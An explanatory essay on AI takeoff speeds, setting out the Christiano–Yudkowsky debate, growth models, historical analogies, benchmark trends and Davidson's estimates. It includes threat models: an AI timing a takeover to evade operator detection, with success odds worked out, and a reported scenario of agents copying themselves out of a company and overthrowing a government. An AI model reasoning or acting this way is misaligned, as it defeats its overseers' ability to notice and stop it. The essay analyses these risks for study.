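If annual growth doubles every year, going from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%, the four years from 6% to 48% multiply output by about 2.2. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though growth goes from ordinary to almost 100% in five years. If growth instead stays at 3% for two years, then reaches 10%, 30% and 100%, the four years before the last one multiply output by only about 1.5, which makes this a fast takeoff. But people would still have seen two years of unprecedented growth before the 100% year, so a takeoff can fail Christiano's test and still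 give a good deal of warning. Yudkowsky forecasts something much more abrupt, with 5% growth until everybody dies.

### Smooth growth that still explodes

A continuous takeoff can end with growth as fast as in a steep one. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described AI research whose speed doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then after another 3. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 24 months. The same arithmetic appears in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about AIs that design their own chips.

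Twelve months of research at the original speed, six months at twice that speed and three months at four times that speed are all the same amount of work. This picture therefore holds only if each doubling takes as much work as the last.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on the mathematics, but Christiano emphasizes that people live through the early doublings. In his series, the first six doublings take more than 23 months in total, and the seventh takes less than a week. He expects the world to change greatly during those first six.

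However, the warning is unevenly spread. Research takes the first of the two years to double in speed. Someone who waits until it is eight times as fast, perhaps because the evidence seems conclusive only then, has three months left.

Yudkowsky could reply that an AI improving itself inside a laboratory does not change the world during the early doublings, since nobody outside sees them. Isolation might hide gradual progress from the public, but it does not make that progress sudden. Christiano anticipated this reply and said that even if the AI works in a corner and never deals with humans, there is still a question of why this self-contained AI civilisation would make almost no progress and then suddenly make very rapid progress.

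Gradualists also argue that a steep takeoff starting with a newly discovered algorithm is less likely than explosive growth from feedback between AI and AI research alone. In addition to the feedback, the steep takeoff requires a leap in performance far larger than computer science usually produces, and the leap has to come just as the feedback is getting started. Yudkowsky raises a similar objection to the gradualists' view, saying that it would take a coincidence for progress to become harder just as AIs took over the work.

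Yudkowsky's best answer to the gradualists is that the leap would start the feedback. If a core of generality exists, finding it is what sets the feedback going, so we should expect the two to come together. The strength of this answer depends on the evidence that such a core exists.

### The crossover

Christiano supports his estimate of years by considering the crossover, the point when AI contributes as much to AI research as human researchers do. On the simplest reckoning, humans and AI together then work about twice as fast as the humans would alone. Current trends show roughly how fast human researchers improve AI, so one can use them to estimate the speed of progress at the crossover. In a continuous takeoff, an AI a thousand times faster than its human colleagues comes well after that point.

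Suppose that humans working alone would double AI's contribution to research every 12 months, and that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Recalculating the speed of research after each doubling gives the following figures.

| AI's contribution (humans' = 1) | Speed of research (humans alone = 1) | Months until AI's contribution doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 10.7 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 9.6 |
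| 1/2 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 (the crossover) | 2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.3 |

AI's contribution takes about 28 months to grow from an eighth of the human contribution to an equal one. All the later doublings, including the infinitely many that the table leaves out, happen within the next 15 months. For AI's contribution to double in an hour when it equals the human contribution, research would have to run more than 4,000 times as fast as in the table. These assumptions therefore rule out a takeoff that is over within hours of AI matching human researchers.

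The weak point of the crossover argument is its assumption that AI reaches the crossover gradually. If one new system took AI's contribution from an eighth of the human level to a hundred times the human level, the AI and human contributions would never be equal, and the pace of human research would be a poor guide to what came next. Christiano can use the crossover argument to estimate the speed of a continuous takeoff, but he still depends on his basic argument to show that the takeoff will be continuous.

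The times in the bottom rows of the table would be longer if later doublings took more work than earlier ones, or if AI researchers ran short of computing power for their experiments. Either problem might also stop the explosion altogether. It is also hard to tell from current trends how fast humans alone would progress, because AI now does part of the work. Its share has to be subtracted, and nobody knows exactly how large it is.

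### How far the moderate views differ

Christiano has never claimed to be sure. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in 2022 he put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three. If he meant fast by his own test, that figure includes cases like the one above, in which growth passes through 10% and 30% on its way to 100%. In that case, he presumably thought Yudkowsky's full picture, in which AI hardly affects the world before takeoff, was less likely than one in three.

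Hanson, who expected growth to spread across a whole economy of competing AIs, disagreed with Yudkowsky more than Christiano does. Others who expect a continuous takeoff disagree mainly about when it will begin and how long it will last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine a century of technological progress happening in a decade. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or even months. Most of their paper is about problems other than AI takeover, which would arise because human institutions would not speed up along with the technology. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

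If technology made a century of progress in a decade and world output kept pace, each year would bring as much growth as ten years do at 3%, or about 34%. Output would double roughly every two years and four months. That is far faster than anything in economic history, but it would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test because output would never double within a single year.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff. He predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. The article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the descent would still be terrifying.

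Timelines vary even more. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The explosion they had in mind would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that the world needs a plan even if the chance is only around 20%.

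### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. From 9 to 11 November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened with the claim he considered most important, that AI has "a high risk" of taking over within three years.

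He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He found the risk hard to estimate, but thought it was "something like a coin flip" over the three years if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower, because governments might slow development. He thought much of the risk lay later in the period, but some lay in the next six to twelve months.

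Christiano gave figures for the shorter period a few days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, released on 16 November. On the current path, without a slowdown, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. Patel's introduction describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of a takeover during that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers did not take precautions that slowed them significantly.

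He expects such speed because AI companies are automating more and more of their own research, and he thinks this feedback loop could rapidly increase the amount and quality of the work that goes into better AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he also pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The continuous view predicts results like these, because it expects very capable AI to be visible to everybody before superintelligence exists.

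In other ways, the danger he describes has become more like the ones in Yudkowsky's stories. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from the interview in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. As in Yudkowsky's DeepMind example, most of this happens before the economy has had time to respond.

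The scenario would probably fail the four-year test as well. World output has not been growing anywhere near 19% a year, the rate that doubles it in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within twelve months, no four-year doubling would have come first, and Christiano's criterion would make it a fast takeoff. Progress could still be continuous in the sense that each AI system was only somewhat better than the last. In 2018 it was natural to expect continuous progress to pass the four-year test, because slightly weaker AI was supposed to have transformed the economy already. But if capability can climb this far in so little time, progress can be continuous and still fail the test.

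Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year does not show that he has adopted the steep view, since someone can expect AI much sooner without expecting a jump. His timelines have shortened a great deal since a 2023 interview with Patel, when he gave powerful AI a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

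In the interview, Christiano said that a great deal would go wrong if superintelligence came within a year, and that people would probably have to slow the process in some way. He then said there was "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". This remark is about how well society would cope, and it does not imply that AI's abilities will make a sudden leap.

He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms, for both initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows, until their security is much better. With security as it is, he argues, if a company built dangerously powerful AI and held it back, someone might steal the system or the methods for building it. A rival such as China could then race ahead, and slowing down would no longer make anyone safer. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently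 got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms.

The proposal makes sense only if there is time to act on it, as there would be if takeoff were continuous and people noticed it early enough. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, acknowledged that few people share his view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. Fixing the security would then take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. That could use up the whole year in which he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence.

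## Whether a slightly weaker AI would have nearly the same effect

Yudkowsky and Christiano first disagree about the fourth premise of Christiano's 2018 argument, that an AI slightly worse than the decisive one would be almost as valuable. Yudkowsky accepts that the weaker AI will exist. In the transcript of their discussion, he complains that Christiano's essay keeps relying on the mistaken intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He says he has trouble thinking of a clear case where this is true. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

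These two examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Shoppers gather at the biggest shop, and people want the currency that others already accept, so a rival with nearly the same product can end up with almost none of the market. This shows how competitors divide a market, but the second-best product might still have been very useful if the best had never appeared.

### From technology to ability to effect

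Yudkowsky's general objection is that steady progress in a technology's design can produce a jump in its impact. The jump can occur in how the design translates into abilities, or in how those abilities translate into effects on the world.

A precursor might contain 19 of the 20 ideas that the final system needs and still have far less than 95% of its intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI system that only starts working once its developers learn about a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he did not think it happens to the leading ones, because their developers have already found the easy improvements.

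A small increase in an AI's ability can cause a large change in its effect on the world. Yudkowsky's main example is concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that is sure it can hide everything has good reason to act. Suppose a takeover requires 50 separate acts, and the operators will shut the AI down if they notice any of them. If each act has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has about an 8% chance of success. At 99% per act, the plan has a 61% chance, and at 99.9% it has a 95% chance. An AI that could calculate these odds would wait, so its operators might never see a failed attempt. An AI that overestimated its ability would try too early and give them a warning.

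Christiano argued that investors would fund a weaker AI first. If somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, and collecting enormous profits for six months. Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the technology, the abilities and the environment all change smoothly, which is the point in dispute. Christiano's argument also assumes that the developers could control the weaker AI well enough to sell its services. Yudkowsky conceded that somebody might make good money for six months from, say, a superhuman translator.

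Yudkowsky is right that the investment argument does not establish the premise on its own. It gives a reason to expect people to build any intermediate AI worth having, but whether such an AI is worth having depends on how intelligence works. Both men looked for evidence of that in how general intelligence emerged in humans, the only case so far.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech", in Yudkowsky's phrase, but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the environment. They cannot drive cars even at ten times the human accident rate, or get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander adds that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first changed little compared with the second, which led to mathematics and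 spaceships.

The step from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was quick by evolutionary standards. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, but if it held, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level too quickly for the economy to complete a four-year doubling in between.

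Yudkowsky bases his belief in a core of generality on this case, in which a small change in design unlocked very wide abilities.

Christiano replied that natural selection barely favoured useful skills such as designing technology, doing science and accumulating culture in chimpanzees, because chimpanzees do not survive by them. Evolution could therefore go millions of years without making simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills. It also cannot select for skills because they will matter to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. When circumstances changed and the skills became advantageous, they improved quickly because the simple changes had not yet been made.

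Alexander compares this to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. AI companies do want their systems to be useful, so on Christiano's account they will make each simple improvement as soon as they can, and no backlog of them will build up.

Yudkowsky agreed that the path to generality should look somewhat different when people are aiming for it, and found it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI would be cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denied that a different path must be smooth. He thought Christiano had explained why the human case might not apply, then gone back to assuming smoothness without giving a positive reason for it. An AI that became general at a crude stage could also have abilities that no early human had, such as writing computer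 code, inspecting its own memories, or running its thoughts faster.

Quintin Pope made a different objection to the analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only slight genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Humans taught their children, so each generation could add to what the last one knew. If this is why the human leap was so large, AI has no equivalent leap ahead, because developers already keep the data, code and trained networks from each generation of AI.

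### Ngo's assessment

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply, which he named the "changing selection pressures argument". He focused on culture because proto-culture is easier to picture than proto-science. The argument depends on both of two claims being true. Ngo gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He stressed that these figures were very rough.

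The 50% may be too low. Humans evolved from an ape much like a chimpanzee in a fairly short time, so some set of fairly simple changes must have been enough, unless the changes were much more complicated than they look. Ngo questions whether they would have helped an animal that lacked the other parts of human intelligence. He considered three explanations for why other species have so little culture.

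He put a 40% probability on culture being of little use to an animal whose general and social skills are below human level. The value of culture may rise steeply as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected number of copies, including the one that fails, is 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 copies at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, and something similar might happen with AI.

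Ngo gave 45% to the explanation that best fits Christiano's argument, which is that culture would have been useful but selection did not favour it. Language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts what the speaker says. Ngo noted that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such obstacles, often starting among relatives. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to acquire without advanced general skills. In that case an AI might also gain important abilities rapidly once it had the prerequisites.

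His doubts about the other claim matter more for AI. Researchers overlook things too. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also asked whether anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much more capable it would make an ape.

An overlooked idea could have a larger effect in AI than in most fields because computing power keeps growing while the idea goes unnoticed. Suppose an idea makes any amount of computing ten times as productive. Researchers would gain the equivalent of another $9 million of computing if they found it when they were using $1 million, and another $9 billion if they found it when they were using $1 billion. Ngo thought that ideas in AI had once mostly replaced computing power, which would smooth progress, but that they might now mostly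 multiply it.

Wanting useful AI may not be enough either. Developers choose what to train a network on, and an automatic process works out the details. If they cannot specify the skills they want, they may train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the right skills emerge, which is closer to what evolution did. Still, Ngo mentioned one reason to expect smoother effects from AI than from animals. An animal must do everything for itself to survive, but people can do the tasks an AI does badly, so an incomplete AI can still be valuable.

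He concluded that Christiano's reply was plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A year later, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo defended a more specific version of that reply. He argued that chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence but nothing that directs it towards technology, because evolution selects strongly for using intelligence that way only where a culture already exists.

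The human case shows that a small change in a brain can have an enormous effect. It is much weaker evidence about how often people looking for such changes would miss one for long enough to cause a jump. Alexander found the analogy awkward for Christiano's position but was persuaded not to put too much weight on it.

### The atomic bomb and the Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's other examples are inventions, and how to interpret them depends heavily on what one measures. The atomic bomb is the best example. AI Impacts estimated that its gain in energy released per kilogram of explosive equaled roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

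Christiano prefers to look at cost. In the next part of his debate with Yudkowsky, he pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. After a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb would have been a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. He called a jump of that size the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI, and thought Yudkowsky was imagining something well beyond it. Yudkowsky answered that one can always find some graph on which even the atomic bomb looks like business as usual.

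Both measures are reasonable for different questions. Cost matters to a general who needs thousands of bombs, but energy per bomb matters more to a city facing a single bomber. A superintelligence that needed to succeed only once would be more like that bomber.

Christiano, Ngo and colleagues record a discussion of whether other technologies are relevant to AI at all. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that the physics of a nuclear chain reaction fixed the power of the first bomb, and that the first steam engine or telescope would not have helped predict it. He argued that the effects of the first general AI will similarly depend on how general intelligence works, and that general intelligence has already taken over the world once. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that if sudden large effects are rare across many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He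 started from about a 5% chance of such an effect and was willing to raise it for nuclear weapons because they relied on entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI, because the human brain did not seem to him a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 went from not flying to flying, a jump in ability by almost any measure. Its first flight covered about 37 metres. Christiano said that somebody had to make the aeroplane much better before it was important, which was why so few people had been working on the problem. In his experience, making valuable technology generally takes a lot of work, and larger rewards attract more people to do it. Yudkowsky agreed about the work but said that core research teams often stop benefiting from extra people at around 50, so twenty people might find something that an industry a thousand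 times larger had missed.

The Wright Flyer supports Yudkowsky's view that a small improvement in technology can produce a sudden new ability, but also Christiano's view that the effects of a new ability grow gradually. It would be a model for a steep takeoff only if it had crossed the Atlantic on its first flight. Yudkowsky thinks AI could make a comparable leap because, unlike an aeroplane, it could improve itself.

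### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky and Christiano examined AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, more closely than any other case. Yudkowsky regards it as a break in the trend that came from fairly few new ideas. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had gained about one "stone" of strength a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached strong amateur level by 2012. About four years later, an early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. Since this early version was already close to the best humans, he concluded that beating them "is really just not a big discontinuity".

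He found the later system AlphaZero more impressive. He estimated that programs had previously improved by about 200 Elo points a year. A 200-point lead means that the stronger side should score about 76%. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, which is 16 years of progress in roughly five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and something more because programs that play against themselves get inflated ratings, but his best guess was still about ten years, up from his initial estimate of five or six.

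Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen the stone as a unit after the fact because it made the history look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. They ended up closer on the numbers than on what to conclude from them. Christiano thought a jump was possible in Go because hardly anybody had invested in it before a large laboratory took it up, whereas AI in general was becoming a huge industry. Yudkowsky saw no reason the decisive system should come from the crowded part of that industry. Companies were already spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about 15 people with Google's chips was building anything like it.

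Christiano's rule makes a firm prediction only if people agree beforehand on how to define the field. Otherwise, after any jump, one can define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded. For example, "Go programs" was a small field within the enormous field of "software". Christiano did agree that if AI's ability to improve AI rose as AlphaZero's strength had, "it would happen extremely fast".

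AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In the field's blind test in 2020, its median score on the hardest group of proteins was 87 out of 100, up from a little under 60 for the first AlphaFold two years earlier. Yudkowsky emphasised that the first version had already surprised specialists and that the second surprised them again. He credited the result to DeepMind's unusual ability to combine many existing techniques in one complicated system. Christiano did not know how large the research community was and guessed that the program's value was fairly small. He said he would be surprised if a given amount of research spending produced something worth vastly more than it cost.

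Yudkowsky did not claim that AlphaFold 2 had a large practical effect. In his view, vaccines already took only about a day to design, and the remaining delay was bureaucratic. AlphaFold 2 is therefore good evidence that ability can jump in a field with many capable researchers, but it did not show such a jump causing one in the economy.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as GPT-2. Yudkowsky said that a whole set of abilities seemed to "click" at once. Christiano's first reaction was that a hundredfold increase in spending is a lot of money, and that GPT-3 was still "really dumb".

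Matthew Barnett, a reader of the debate, tried to settle the matter by plotting models' results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its score on that test. Gwern argued that nobody had worked out in advance at which score models would gain the ability to learn a new task from a few examples, or could say what the next improvement would bring.

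Barnett and Gwern were both right, because they were making different claims. Barnett's graph shows that a hundredfold increase in model size improved prediction about as much as expected. Gwern argued that nobody knew how to convert better prediction into useful skills.

Early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks, seemed to support Gwern's view. The average score rose slowly as models grew from ten million parameters to ten billion and then much faster, with scores on some tasks rising from near zero to almost human level. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that people had tended to submit tasks that small models could not do and large ones were just beginning to manage. The average score on such tasks would accelerate late even if each ability followed an ordinary S-shaped curve.

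In a conversation with Ngo published in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's broad but shallow skills were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

### How often technologies jump

Arguing from single cases settles little, since each side can always find another. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, instead measured how many years of earlier progress each new record represented. Across 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building, its researchers found ten events that they judged to be reliable examples of jumps of at least a hundred years.

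The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt was a huge jump in the height of the tallest structures. They had taken about seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and the pyramid was 62.5 metres tall. The extra height equalled more than 43,000 years of earlier progress if the old trend is extended as a straight line, or about 11,500 years if growth is assumed to be a constant percentage. For smaller jumps, the choice between these assumptions can determine whether there was a jump at all.

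Ten events in 38 trends is too high an estimate of how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain a jump, and a single trend can contain more than one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by starting from a general list of technologies, and still estimated about a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. The chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level should be lower, which is one reason Shah preferred a figure nearer 5%. AI Impacts called the underlying rate "extremely low" and had seen no argument that convinced it to expect a higher rate for AI.

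The jumps on the list lend some support to both views. Many were in a single feature that had little to do with overall value. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells some 40 kilometres into the air, far above any earlier record, but achieved little militarily. Other jumps came when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, and the first to do so was much faster than any ship. If general intelligence has such a threshold, steady progress towards it would not protect against a sudden jump.

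### Recent trends in language models

Since the 2021 debate, researchers have developed broader measures of AI ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that its growth might have sped up in 2024. The best model they tested had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and reported in December 2025 that the best score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

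In both findings, the trend became steeper, with no single model far above the rest. Christiano's view predicts this pattern, and Yudkowsky's is consistent with it because he also expected straight lines until shortly before the end.

The best recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Seven months is far less than the ten years that Christiano allowed AlphaZero, but this modest lead was enough to change how Anthropic released the model and abruptly affect who could use it.

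Averaging hides jumps, which is another reason why smooth curves cannot settle the dispute. If an index gives equal weight to 40 tests and a new model goes from 10% to 90% on one of them, the index rises by only two points. That test might measure the ability to run a research project unaided, which would matter more than everything the other 39 measure.

Even a curve that measures exactly the right ability does not show where the thresholds for real-world effects lie. Suppose a company can hand over a job only when an AI can reliably do a week's work without help. If an AI can now work alone for one hour, and that time doubles every seven months, it will reach a 40-hour week in about three years. The AI improves at a steady rate throughout, but the company replaces nobody for three years and then might replace whole departments. If other jobs need only an hour or a day of independent work,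 AI can take them over earlier, and the total effect is gradual. Benchmarks do not show how many jobs become replaceable at each level of ability, or whether taking over the world requires far more ability than the most demanding job.

Christiano responded to this sort of uncertainty by forecasting things that people plainly care about, such as the jobs AI does and the money customers pay for it. He expected those to rise gradually too. Yudkowsky said he cared little about such figures, and that the trends people can measure "don't tell us much we want to know".

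## How fast AI could improve itself

Most of those measured trends come from years when people did nearly all the research. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what will happen once AI takes over that work. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky puts the gap at a month, or perhaps an hour if events are more extreme than even he expects. He complains that Christiano's "before" implicitly means "five years before", although the sentence would be just as true if it meant five days.

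He based the figure of a month on human history. Over the past 10,000 years, a very short time on the scale of evolution, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He did not explain how he converted this to a month. As a share of the seven million years since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees', 10,000 years corresponds to about five weeks of AI's roughly seventy-year history. As a share of the 500 million years since the Cambrian, it corresponds to twelve hours. The result depends too much on the starting point for the method to give a useful estimate of the gap, though it does illustrate that a stage can be real and still be very short.

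Whether AI research has a tipping point, as in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, depends mainly on two quantities that economists already had a way to express mathematically.

### A model with two exponents

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much AI labour those chips can supply. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to *S*.

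Doubling the effort multiplies research output by 2^λ. λ is at most 1, and probably less, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so every time *S* doubles, the percentage gain from a given amount of research effort shrinks by a factor of 2^β. Together, these effects make the growth rate of *S* proportional to *S*^(λ − β). The growth rate rises if λ/β is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this equation to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. The equation is the same as the one in the opening section, with *r* = 1 + λ − β.

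If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) times as long as the one before, or about 93%, and an infinite number of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes a little over three. The first ten, which together make the software about a thousand times better, take 3.7 years, and each later set of ten takes half as long as the one before. The curve therefore goes to infinity after about seven and a half years.

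With a lower λ of 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, so the first ten take seven years and the next ten take fourteen. The AI keeps improving itself forever, but more and more slowly.

Both curves are continuous, with no day when AI goes from mediocre to great at self-improvement, but one of them still explodes. In this model, Christiano is right about the order of events, and Yudkowsky is right that smooth improvement in the cause doesn't prevent a runaway effect, although the runaway takes years.

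The two cases differ by 0.2 in one exponent, and nobody can measure λ or β that precisely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a deeper problem: whether growth goes to infinity depends on the returns at every level, including those a company hasn't yet observed. A company therefore can't confirm an explosion from accelerating growth or rule one out from slowing growth. *S* measures the quantity of labour the chips supply but not its quality, so if AI researchers became cleverer as well as cheaper, progress would be faster than the model predicts.

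### What a takeoff of days would need

Since λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, each doubling in this model takes more than half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes six months, all the later ones together must take more than another six. The curve does end with a burst lasting days, but only very late. In the first case above, *S* has already doubled about 81 times when ten days remain, improving by a factor of 2 × 10^24. Software would almost certainly have hit some limit long before that.

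The first doubling would have to take about 32 hours for the same exponents to produce a thousandfold improvement in ten days. A project that accelerated gradually to that pace would first have had some years of extraordinary progress, which would count as part of the takeoff.

The equation also treats improvement as a continuous flow. In practice, a person or an AI has to design a system, train it and deploy it before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't go to infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, developing a better way to train a model takes months, and changing the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. An AI could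 rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the model inside stayed the same. Ten days is too short for even one cycle that includes a three-month training run.

If each cycle of self-improvement multiplies ability by a fixed factor, and the cycle has a minimum length, growth accelerates until the cycle reaches that minimum and is then steadily exponential. If ability doubled every month, it would still grow 4,096-fold in a year. This would be the kind of continuous takeoff Christiano describes, with each system only twice as good as the last, but it would leave governments very little time to respond.

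Yudkowsky's scenarios fall outside the growth model. An AI could have access to its own code, make copies of itself and experiment on them, and he points out that humans have no experience of doing this with their own minds. He also thinks that any AI able to transform the world quickly would already undergo an intelligence explosion if its operators let it run for longer, in which case it wouldn't have to wait for a training run. So a takeoff of days needs either very large gains without retraining or a single discovery worth many doublings. The second possibility returns to the argument about a core of generality, and the growth model can't show whether such a discovery exists.

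### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimates the length of a takeoff, from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute grows with higher spending, better chips and better algorithms, and it grows faster as AI does more of the research.

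Davidson's best guess was that the AI at the end of the takeoff would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the AI at the start. That would take just under six years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. He expected growth to be faster than fivefold a year and thought it could reach a hundredfold. He guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would speed the research up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

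The factor of 10,000 was very uncertain. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and by the usual rules a model three times as large needs about ten times as much training compute, so the gap might be small. But AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it might use its memory and its huge stock of training examples to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest.

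Davidson gave these probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research | Whole economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | | |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

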